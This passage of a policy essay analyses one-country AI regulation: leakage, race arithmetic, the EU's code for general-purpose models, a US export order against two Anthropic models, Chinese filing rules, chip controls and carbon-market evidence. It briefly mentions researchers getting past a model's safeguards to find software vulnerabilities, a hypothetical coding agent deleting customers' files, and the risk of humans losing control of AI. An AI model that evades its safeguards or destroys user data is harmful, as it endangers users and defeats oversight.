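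Leakage includes only the increase caused by the rule, and AI is growing quickly almost everywhere regardless. Suppose training runs in B rise from 200 to 260 in the year after A's law takes effect, but would have reached 230 without it. Only 30 of the 60 additional runs are then leakage. Nobody can observe what B would have done without A's law, so any estimate depends on a comparison with similar countries or an earlier trend.

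AI activity can move out of a regulated country in several ways. A developer may move its training abroad or sell its chips to a foreign company. Customers may switch to foreign models, giving foreign developers more money for research. Engineers may also take jobs elsewhere. Rules that cover a company's operations abroad can prevent it from moving its training to escape regulation, but they can't prevent the other shifts, and its rivals may benefit even if it stays.

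A count of training runs can understate the problem if the runs are more dangerous in their new location. If each extra run in B is twice as dangerous as one that A prevented, a leakage rate of 50 per cent cancels the whole benefit, and a higher rate makes the world less safe. The runs that A's law prevented would have been loosely governed too, however, and if they had the same 10 per cent risk as runs in B, leakage would have to exceed 100 per cent to do harm. The fivefold difference between the earlier probabilities of 10 and 2 per cent does not apply here, because it compares runs in B with runs under A's strict rules, not with the runs A prevented.

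The rate can also be negative. If B copies A's rule, or if B's developers depend on A's research and slow down when A does, risky activity falls in both places.

Even an accurate leakage rate does little to help predict who will build a particular system first, because a rate of just 5 per cent could include the one project that overtakes the leader. The leakage rate is the most important figure for harms that grow with total activity, such as fraud, but the delay to the leading project is more useful for analysing a race.

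### Would regulation hand over the lead?

President Trump made a version of the case against one-sided regulation in an interview with Ross Douthat broadcast on 8 November 2026 (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, but didn't want regulation to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

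Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes more of Trump's reasoning, including "If we don't have it, China's going to have it" and his claim that China had no guardrails. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University replied in Global Times that China had a fairly complete regulatory system, including special rules for AI agents and human-like AI, and that the competition need not be zero-sum. Trump's claim about guardrails is wrong for AI services offered to the public but closer to the truth for models that a company uses only internally.

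Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that a country cannot gain security by giving up regulation. He says the opposing view depends on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. If every state removes its safeguards to keep up with the others, he argues, all become more vulnerable to information warfare, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

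Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think the United States should work on safety both alone and with others, and they warn that a race could provoke a war or end with humans losing control of AI. Which country wins the race matters much less if the winner can't control its own system.

Much of this dispute comes down to a simple sum:

remaining lead = original lead − delay from regulation + time saved by safety work − time gained by the rival

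If the leader starts 6.5 months ahead, regulation delays it by four months, better safety work saves it one and the rival gains two, the leader is still 1.5 months ahead. People who disagree about one-sided regulation usually assume different values for at least one of these numbers, but few state them.

#### How much time regulation costs

The delay depends more on the kind of rule than on how strict it sounds. A company can publish a safety framework while its engineers keep working. A 30-day review before release delays each model by up to a month, but the delays needn't accumulate, because the company can train the next model in the meantime. But an order to halt training for six months could use up nearly all of the lead that Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress estimate the United States has.

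This makes general statements about whether regulation loses the race rather unhelpful. A careful supporter of Trump's view could accept audits and incident reports while opposing a long pause. Trump's comments are consistent with this position, because he objected to rules that would put the country far behind but didn't say which rules would do that.

#### How large the lead is

Abiri sees no sense in giving up safety for a temporary gain in speed, because advantages disappear quickly. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

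However, when the lead is short, winning by a few months may bring little lasting benefit, as Abiri says, but a few months of delay could also be enough for the rival to overtake. Which matters more depends on whether a brief lead can be decisive. If it can, even a small delay is a serious loss. Losing first place for a few months matters much less if the rival soon catches up anyway and neither side can use the interval to dominate the other.

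Trump's position has the opposite problem. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead "by a lot", but a country with a larger lead can regulate more without losing it.

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby argues that national power could depend more on which country puts AI to work across its economy than on which builds the best model. If so, rules that delay the most dangerous models by a few months might barely weaken a country, while rules that discourage hospitals and factories from using ordinary AI could weaken it considerably.

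#### Whether safety work saves time

Abiri says that companies find well-designed rules helpful, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that clear rules reduce uncertainty. He compares AI with the car industry, where he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This is too simple, because both companies also benefited from subsidies. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to an AI race measured in months.

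A more direct reason to expect some savings, given in the LessWrong discussion, is that an AI system may have to be safe in certain respects to work at all in the real world. A coding agent that deletes its customers' files is dangerous and hard to sell, so preventing this improves the product.

But a company has good reason to do such work without a law. In the small race model, suppose that the first 0.2 of safety takes no extra time. Both teams add it, then face the same choice as before about how much more to add. They still stop at 0.5, so the risk is still 50 per cent. Laws are most needed for precautions that slow a company down, and safety work that benefits the company doesn't settle what to do about those.

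Regulation could still save time where companies can't solve a problem on their own. For example, a common testing standard might spare each company from negotiating separately with every large customer. Investigations and emergency restrictions after a serious accident could also delay the whole industry by months, and no single company takes that full delay into account when it decides how careful to be.

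#### How the rival responds

China could respond to stricter American rules by speeding up, continuing as before, or adopting similar rules, but people who argue that the United States would lose its lead by regulating often treat China's speed as fixed. If China adopted similar rules and they delayed it by three months, the time gained by the rival in the earlier sum would be −3 months instead of 2. The American lead would then be 6.5 − 4 + 1 + 3 = 6.5 months, the same as at the start.

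China may also slow down without choosing to. If part of its progress comes from distilling American models, a delay in the United States leaves it with less to copy. A follower that relies on copying can close most of a gap but will find it harder to take the lead, so a nine-month American delay might not produce the three-month Chinese lead that simple subtraction gives. The United States can also regulate at home while restricting China's access to chips, as it already tries to do.

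Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American restraint carries less risk than Trump suggests, and an American sprint could create the competitor he fears. If they are wrong, a Chinese developer with enough chips could use an American pause to get ahead. Chinese officials may not yet know how they would respond to a pause, since that would depend partly on why they thought the United States had slowed down.

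## What happened when one government acted alone

The race models show that much depends on how developers and other governments respond to one state's rules. Five cases provide some evidence of these responses. Three concern AI models, one concerns chips, and the fifth is the EU's carbon market, included because it started in 2005 and economists have had time to measure leakage from it.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

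The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

Most of the leading American developers have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in another way. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

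No Chinese developer is on the list. Chinese developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by early August 2026. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology news site, names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese-owned signatory. It suggests that signing might put a developer in conflict with China's limits on sending frontier model weights abroad.

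Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. These requests do not mean that any company has broken the rules, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

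#### Has there been a Brussels effect?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. She argues that a state can set standards for the whole world without anyone's agreement if five conditions hold:

- Its market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its officials have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
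- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market.

The effect is "de facto" when companies follow EU rules worldwide for their own convenience, and "de jure" when other governments copy the rules into their own laws.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably have both de facto and de jure effects. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely for large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems. This part of the forecast is still untested because the EU has postponed its rules for those systems. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so the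 behavior of frontier developers is not the best test of the forecast.

The last of Bradford's conditions partly holds for frontier models. Training a second model just for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a European duty to test a model or protect its weights is likely to affect the model Americans use too. But a company can easily switch off a feature for European users or launch it there later. EU rules on training and security should therefore have more influence abroad than EU rules on the finished service.

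There is some evidence that the EU has influenced American companies. *EU, AI 규제 칼 빼들었다…오픈AI·구글도 출시 전 심사받는다* (고, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had agreed to give the EU access to its Mythos model after months of requests. The agreement came at about the time the Commission gained its enforcement powers. A few days earlier, OpenAI had set out how its safety work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

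OpenAI's document is evidence of compliance but only weak evidence that the company changed its conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks for dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the EU's code existed, and the code's drafters drew on such practices. A developer that follows the code everywhere may therefore be doing what it would have done anyway, or what California's law already requires.

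The de jure effect is weaker still. Chatham House finds that many governments that might have copied the EU have either turned away from strict regulation or put more effort into their relations with Washington or Beijing. The EU has also failed to persuade President Trump to join a global pact on AI, although Uuk reports that it renewed its efforts after the American elections in November.

#### Products withheld from Europe

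Companies have kept some AI products out of Europe, but mostly because of privacy and competition laws rather than AI laws. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed unpredictable privacy regulation, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Apple delayed several AI features there the same year, citing the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. A study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also identified data protection as the obstacle.

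These delays show that European rules can keep a product from European users without changing it anywhere else. They are weak evidence about the effects of the duties for frontier models. No leading American developer has so far left the European market because of those duties.

The EU's enforcement record is also very short. In November, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament was still urging the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. Nobody can know how strong the Brussels effect is for frontier AI until a developer has to choose between making an expensive change and losing its European customers.

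### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The European Commission spent months asking for access to Mythos, while the US Department of Commerce cut off access to the model's successor within days of release. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations working on cyber defence.

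| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order arrives in the early evening, and Anthropic announces that it is disabling both models for all customers |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

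#### Who lost access

Press accounts differ on who originally had access to the models. Only a small group of vetted organisations had received Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Observer, for example, wrongly reported that both models had gone only to the vetted group.

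The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, quoted in a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". These rules define a foreign person as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered foreign visitors in California and some Anthropic employees, but it did not itself ban Americans from using the models.

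Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. To be sure of complying, the company shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

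Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions cited in the letter. The first is a regulation on exports that foreign military intelligence services might use. It applies only to some countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. The second, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

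A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. The strongest argument for the government is that access makes distillation possible and so gives away some of the technology. The Harvard analysis questions this argument because the same rules don't treat finished software as a controlled release inside the United States, even though a skilled person could reconstruct some of its source code.

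On 18 June four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, raised similar questions in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process the law requires for naming an emerging technology, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A legal technology company sued the government five days later. Commerce lifted the controls a week after that, before the courts had settled whether the order was lawful.

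#### How the company and other governments responded

Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

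If Anthropic is right about the other models, the order could have done little to keep this ability away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did not publish its own evidence. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), which is a rather vague standard for other developers to follow.

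The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the improvised handling of the case had convinced him that Washington needed a permanent body to review frontier models.

Allied governments learned that they could lose an American model overnight. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened some allies' cyber capabilities. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned Trump and the heads of several AI companies that cutting off access like this would harm the companies as well as their European customers.

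Huxiu links the episode to growing European interest in Chinese open models, which no foreign government can switch off. Siemens, for instance, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into some of its industrial software. A shift to Chinese models because of the order would be a form of leakage, but cost is another reason to switch. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to a DeepSeek model. Nobody has shown how many companies would have stayed with American models without the order.

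The case shows that a host state can stop a public model within about a day, without passing a new law, if the company runs the model on servers it controls and chooses to comply. A company that fought the order in court might have kept its model online longer. The order didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from working with the models or training new ones.

### China's approval process for public AI services

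China's assessment and filing rules took effect in August 2023 and apply only to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. The United States had no equivalent, so Chinese developers had an extra step to complete before launching a finished model.

Many companies complied. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, so the process did not prevent a crowded market.

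The rules may have delayed some launches, especially early on. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Baidu probably spent part of that time improving the product, and it had been letting in users by invitation.

#### Did Chinese developers fall further behind?

There is little sign that they did. The performance gap that Abiri cites fell from 9 to 2 per cent between January 2024 and February 2025, when the rule was already in force. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed its reasoning model, o1. Estimates from 2026 still put the American lead at only six or seven months.

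These estimates usually compare models by release date, which makes it harder to see what the rule does. If a Chinese developer finishes a model five months after its American rival and then spends two months on the filing, it releases the model seven months later than its rival, even though it was only five months behind in the laboratory. Research can continue during the filing, as it can during other reviews before release, so the filing is a real burden on the business but hardly affects who reaches a new capability first.

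#### Why the shortage of chips gets in the way

American chip controls began in October 2022, ten months before the Chinese rule took effect. Both applied to all of China, so there is no comparison group of Chinese frontier developers that faced only the chip limits or only the filing duty.

The limited evidence suggests that chips matter far more than the filing rule. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese developers are also closer to the frontier than the Institute for Progress would expect from their chips alone, so there is no obvious shortfall that the filing rule could explain.

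The approval rule could still be holding Chinese developers back, and copying from American models or the skill of Chinese engineers could be hiding the effect. France's Mistral offers a rough comparison. It never had to get a model approved before launch and still hasn't overtaken the best Chinese developers, but it has only a small share of their compute.

A better test would compare how long Chinese companies take to launch finished models in China and abroad. Another would track what happens if China suddenly gets many more foreign chips while the filing rule stays the same. The United States came close to providing the second test in 2026.

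The case also can't show what stricter safety rules would do. The Chinese assessment mostly covers content, and developers can adjust a model after its main training so that it refuses political questions. A rule requiring developers to halt training until they had ruled out a dangerous capability would affect the research itself.

### American chip export controls

Chip controls differ from the other cases because they are meant to slow developers in another country. They matter for regulation by one country alone because a leading state could use them to protect its lead while it regulates at home.

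In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The rules bind American companies and foreign manufacturers that use American technology, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Japan and the Netherlands, where other important equipment makers are based, introduced their own controls in 2023. China retaliated. In December 2024, for example, it banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States.

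Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing slightly weaker chips for China that it could still legally sell there. The Commerce Department extended the rules to those chips a year later, but DeepSeek had enough of them to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The early controls therefore restrained Chinese developers less than the department had intended.

#### Evidence of an effect

The clearest effect is on China's ability to make substitutes. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's production of AI compute could fall from less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's to about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's chips are improving, but the controls limit how it can increase production, while Nvidia's output keeps growing quickly.

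A company's chip supply also limits how many customers it can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and open models explain some of this gap, so the controls can't account for all of it. Lower revenue leaves the Chinese companies less to spend on their next models.

The effect on capabilities is much less certain. The short American lead could mean that the controls achieve little, or that China would have caught up without them. The second possibility is hard to rule out, because Chinese companies have the engineers, electricity and money to use far more chips than they now have.

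#### Evasion

Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI compute, and trade records suggest that one route ran through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling, though differences in how the two countries' customs offices record goods could explain part of it.

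More than four years after the first controls, officials were still closing fairly obvious gaps. Renting chips abroad was often legal, so Commerce issued a rule on overseas data centres in November 2026. A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its list of restricted businesses. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025.

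#### Relaxation

In December 2025, while its agents were investigating smuggling, the American government agreed to let Nvidia sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

If all of these were as powerful as an H200, they would have added about 880,000 H100-equivalents to China's supply, an increase of a third over the 2.7 million it had at the end of 2025 by one of ChinaTalk's estimates. But none of the approved chips had been delivered by May, and Nvidia has since said it stopped H200 shipments to China. Members of Congress from both parties now want a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese customers.

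A forecaster would have expected a large increase in Chinese compute based on the number of approvals, and would have missed the change of policy by reading only the original rules. The effect of chip controls depends heavily on how officials use their discretion from month to month, so the controls are an unreliable basis for planning a long domestic slowdown.

The United States never combined the controls with binding federal limits on its own frontier developers, so whatever time they gained went into faster development or ordinary business. It is therefore unknown whether the controls would hold long enough to cover a pause. China might also treat such a combination as an attempt to stay ahead rather than as a safety measure, and refuse to adopt similar limits.

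### What Europe's carbon market shows about leakage

Nobody has measured how much activity moved abroad as a result of the four AI cases, so none of them provides a leakage rate. The EU emissions trading system does provide one. Since 2005 it has required thousands of power stations and factories to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the total number of allowances, and companies can trade them. Most competitors outside Europe paid nothing for their emissions in the early years, so European industry feared that production would move abroad.

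Economists expected some leakage. In 2014, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined the results of 25 studies that used economic models of climate policy. When a group of countries acted without a charge on imports, the models typically gave leakage rates between 5 and 25 per cent, with an average of 14 per cent.

#### What studies found afterwards

Studies of what companies actually did have mostly found less leakage than this, or none they could detect. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, a 2022 paper by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, used company reports to track the emissions of 1,122 multinationals by region from 2007 to 2014, including 261 subject to the European system. These companies already had sites abroad, so they should have found it easiest to move production. The paper found no evidence that they had shifted emissions out of Europe, even in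 industries that use a lot of energy.

Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan looked at trade instead, in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (2019). They found no sign that the carbon emitted to make Europe's imports had risen most in the industries with the highest costs under the system, as it should have if Europe had replaced its own production with imports.

In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024), Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers in the EU's emissions trading system with similar companies outside it. The regulated companies cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent, mainly by investing in cleaner production. There was no detectable fall in their output and no sign that they had bought more from unregulated suppliers.

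In a 2019 study of German multinationals, Nicolas Koch and Houdou Basse Mama found that the system had not increased investment outside the EU on average, but a small group of companies did invest more there. These companies came from industries such as machinery rather than steel or cement, and could move more easily because they had less money tied up in any one plant. Simone Borghesi and colleagues found that regulated Italian companies expanded production at their foreign subsidiaries, especially in industries that trade a lot.

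The early studies that found no evidence of leakage may have missed a small effect, because energy prices, wages and demand were all changing at the same time. Conditions were also mild, since allowances cost less than €10 a tonne for much of 2012 to 2017 and industries at risk of leakage received most of theirs free. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace emits roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide. Allowances for those emissions would cost about €20 at €10 a tonne, and about €160 at the €80 or so that allowances have often cost since. The early studies can't show whether the higher price will cause leakage once the free allowances are gone.

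#### How other governments responded

The EU met much more resistance when its rules reached abroad. In 2012 it tried to make airlines pay for the emissions of flights into and out of Europe, including the parts over other countries. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the United States passed a law that let its transportation secretary stop American airlines from complying. The EU gave way and limited the requirement to flights within Europe, at first temporarily.

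From January 2026, EU importers of steel, cement and several other goods owe a charge for the carbon emitted in making them, so that foreign producers no longer have an advantage in the European market. The EU's rules for AI models are similar in that they apply to foreign models sold in Europe as well as to European ones. Neither measure affects what foreign companies make and sell outside Europe.

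#### Where AI development is different

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so the harm depends on the total from all countries. Europe's low carbon leakage, meaning that few emissions moved abroad, is therefore more relevant to AI harms that also add up across countries, such as fraud, than to a single system that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

Being first also matters less in heavy industry than in AI. A European steelmaker that loses three months to a new rule can still compete with its rivals afterwards, but an AI developer in a close race may not be able to.

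AI developers may also be more mobile than the factories in these studies. Data centres are as hard to move as steelworks, but a developer can rent compute in another country and send a copy of its model there in a few hours. In this respect, developers are more like the German machinery makers that did invest abroad. Export controls and the need to secure the model's weights make such a move harder, and few countries have enough spare chips to host a frontier project.

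The costs are also hard to compare. A duty to publish a safety framework probably costs a frontier developer a tiny part of its budget, much like a low carbon price with free allowances. The European evidence is moderately reassuring about rules of that kind. A six-month halt to training would be more like closing a factory, and the European system never required anything similar.

The last difference is that emissions are easier to measure than AI risk. Factories report their emissions every year to independent checkers, and a tonne in 2014 is the same as a tonne in 2007. AI risk has no comparable unit, and a training run that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now. Researchers studying leakage from an AI law would first have to decide what to count, then wait several years for enough data.

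## Scenarios that give each leading state its own value

Past cases don't show how China would respond to strict American limits on AI, or how the United States would respond to strict Chinese ones. Scenario writers can explore both questions by using a state profile instead of a single world value. Some scenarios already treat the two countries separately. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an American developer and a Chinese one racing towards superintelligence, and its two endings depend on whether the American side slows down.

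### Building a state profile

A state needs its own value if changing its rules could affect who builds the most dangerous systems or how carefully they build them. The United States and China clearly qualify. States that mainly affect the supply of chips, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking equipment, also matter, but planners can record their influence as a change in American or Chinese compute.

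The EU is a harder case because it has detailed rules but no developer that could be first to a new capability. According to Orlowski, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, the EU is usually seen as weaker in technology than the other two but able to shape events through regulation, standards and the size of its market. Its value should therefore measure whether it would close that market to a dangerous model. One possible test is whether the European Commission has ever ordered a developer to withdraw such a model. CERRE advises the EU to work with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan to offer an alternative to the two "digital empires" rather than imitate them.

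Treating the EU as a third leading state would exaggerate its power over models that companies use internally and never sell in Europe, but leaving it out would miss its effect on American developers that want European customers. This effect is greatest when American rules are loose, because European rules may then be the strictest these developers face.

#### Levels that people can check

Scores from 0 to 100 are convenient for arithmetic, but levels tied to facts are easier to check. A planner concerned with catastrophic risk might use these three:

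| Level | What an observer would find |
|---|---|
| Loose | Developers can train a model and use it internally without telling officials about its dangers |
| Middle | Developers must assess catastrophic risks and report them, even for internal models, but no agency has a clear power to halt training |
| Strict | Outsiders examine the most capable models before internal use, and an agency has the legal power and the staff to halt training |

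A state gets the highest level at which it meets every condition. On this scale the United States is at the middle level because of California's law, and China is at the loose level because its rules exempt internal use. Someone more worried about chatbots with millions of users would set different conditions, and China would do better on them.

The tests should measure limits on developers rather than government control in general. CERRE rates jurisdictions on a scale of state control, with China near the top, and finds that American federal policy has been moving toward more state control, mainly to win the race with China. A government that used its control to speed up its developers would score highly on CERRE's scale but could still be rated loose in the table.

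Laws and official actions are enough to set each state's present value. Values for later years are forecasts, so it is better to give each possible level a probability and a reason, such as a bill before Congress, than to pick one and treat it as known.

#### Too many combinations

Three states with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Adding one more uncertainty, such as whether AI progress is fast or slow, would double this to 54, which is too many scenarios to write or read.

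Some combinations add very little. If the United States can already halt training, it matters less whether the EU would withdraw the finished model, so the nine combinations with a strict United States can be reduced to three, one for each Chinese level. This lowers the total to 21. Giving the EU only two levels, willing or unwilling to withdraw a model, lowers it further to 15.

Schiff notes that some combinations are more feasible than others because the features of AI governance depend on one another. For example, a treaty that binds both leading states would probably not last if one of them openly kept its own governance loose.

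Planners should drop a combination for being unstable only if it would end before anything important could happen. One-sided regulation may look unstable because the strict state will eventually relax its rules or the other will copy them, but that could take two years, and a developer might need only a few months to build a dangerous system.

### Four combinations of strict and loose

The smallest useful profile has two states and two levels. Officials can't reliably halt training at either the middle level or the loose one, so both count as loose. Suppose the United States is ahead by either two months (a short lead) or a year (a long lead).

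#### Both strict

Officials in both countries can stop a dangerous project, so developers on both sides must wait until they satisfy inspectors. The main worry is secret cheating. In one ending of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss a ban on using AI chips and estimate that a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of a country's earlier compute could do research only about 5 per cent as fast as before. If all open research stopped, a secret Chinese project at that speed would need 40 months to close a two-month gap and 20 years to close a one-year gap.

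A long lead makes cheating by the follower less dangerous, but it can make an agreement harder to reach, because the leader has less reason to sign and the follower may not want to stay in second place permanently. With a short lead, both governments have more to fear from the race and from each other's hidden computing clusters. If one government let the other's inspectors or monitoring equipment into its data centres, that would be much stronger evidence of progress toward an agreement than a joint statement.

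#### Both loose

Developers race, and each government points to the other as a reason not to intervene, so safety depends mostly on what companies choose to do. If the lead is short, a company that finds a serious problem may carry on because it fears losing first place. A long lead gives it time to investigate, but no law requires it to do so, and its closest competitors may be in its own country. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies are three to nine months behind the leader, so some are closer than the Chinese developer, which is about six months behind in mid-2026.

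An early sign of this scenario would be a developer reporting alarming behaviour in an internal model and then resuming work before officials in either country had examined it.

#### Only one strict

If strict rules score 80 and loose rules score 20, as before, the two worlds where only one country has strict rules have the same average. But by the earlier rounded compute shares, strict rules cover five-sixths of the two countries' compute in one world and one-sixth in the other.

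| | Only the United States strict | Only China strict |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 50 |
| Share of the two countries' compute under strict rules | 83% | 17% |
| Likely course | The leader slows down and China catches up | The leader carries on and its lead grows |
| Effect of a short lead | China may overtake within months | China gives up a real chance of being first |
| Effect of a long lead | The United States has time for safety work | Little changes, since China was unlikely to be first |
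| Early sign | Congress lets officials halt internal use while China keeps its exemption | China ends its exemption while a similar American bill fails |

For training compute alone, the contrast would be even greater.

#### If the United States is strict, what does China do?

China could copy the American limits, ignore them or exploit them. Suppose the limits cut the speed of American progress by half. The time that China needs to catch up is:

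months to catch up = lead in months / (Chinese speed − American speed)

A speed of 1 means a normal month's progress every month, so the American speed is 0.5.

| China's response | Chinese speed | 2-month lead | 6.5-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the limits | 0.5 | Never | Never | Never |
| Ignores them | 1 | 4 months | 13 months | 24 months |
| Exploits them | 1.25 | 2.7 months | 8.7 months | 16 months |

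The speeds are invented, but they illustrate how the length of a possible American slowdown depends on the country's lead over China. With a lead of 6.5 months, close to current estimates, the United States could slow down for a year before China caught up, assuming China ignored the slowdown. With a two-month lead, the slowdown could last only slightly longer than a round of testing.

China may be most likely to ignore the limits at first, because that requires no new decision. The government could exploit the limits by pooling chips for one developer or recruiting engineers frustrated by American rules, but a chip shortage would restrict how much it could speed up. A Chinese developer that relied on copying American models might even slow down. At a speed of 0.75, it would need 26 months to close a 6.5-month gap.

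China has more reason to copy the limits if it can see that American developers have slowed down, and why. A secret American order might restrain developers just as well as a public law, but it would give Chinese officials nothing to copy and no evidence that restraint was safe for them.

#### If China is strict, what does the United States do?

If China alone halves its speed, the American lead grows by six months a year, from 6.5 months to 12.5 after the first year. The United States would then lose fairly little by copying the Chinese limits. President Trump's fear that regulation would put the country in second place would also be less convincing, because China would no longer be moving at full speed.

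The United States might instead treat Chinese caution as an opportunity, tightening chip controls and encouraging its developers to build a decisive lead. Ignoring China would look similar from outside, since American developers already compete hard with one another. The main difference would be in policy, because a government pursuing a lead could deliberately try to keep China behind when the gap might otherwise be temporary.

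That would make Chinese restraint hard to sustain. As the gap grows in *AI 2027*, Chinese officials consider physically breaking into an American data centre to steal a model, or moving against Taiwan, whose factories make most American AI chips. A strict China could also drop its rules. The world in which only China is strict is therefore less peaceful than the growing American lead suggests, and a scenario should follow it long enough to include China's reaction.

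### How published scenarios separate countries

#### AI 2027

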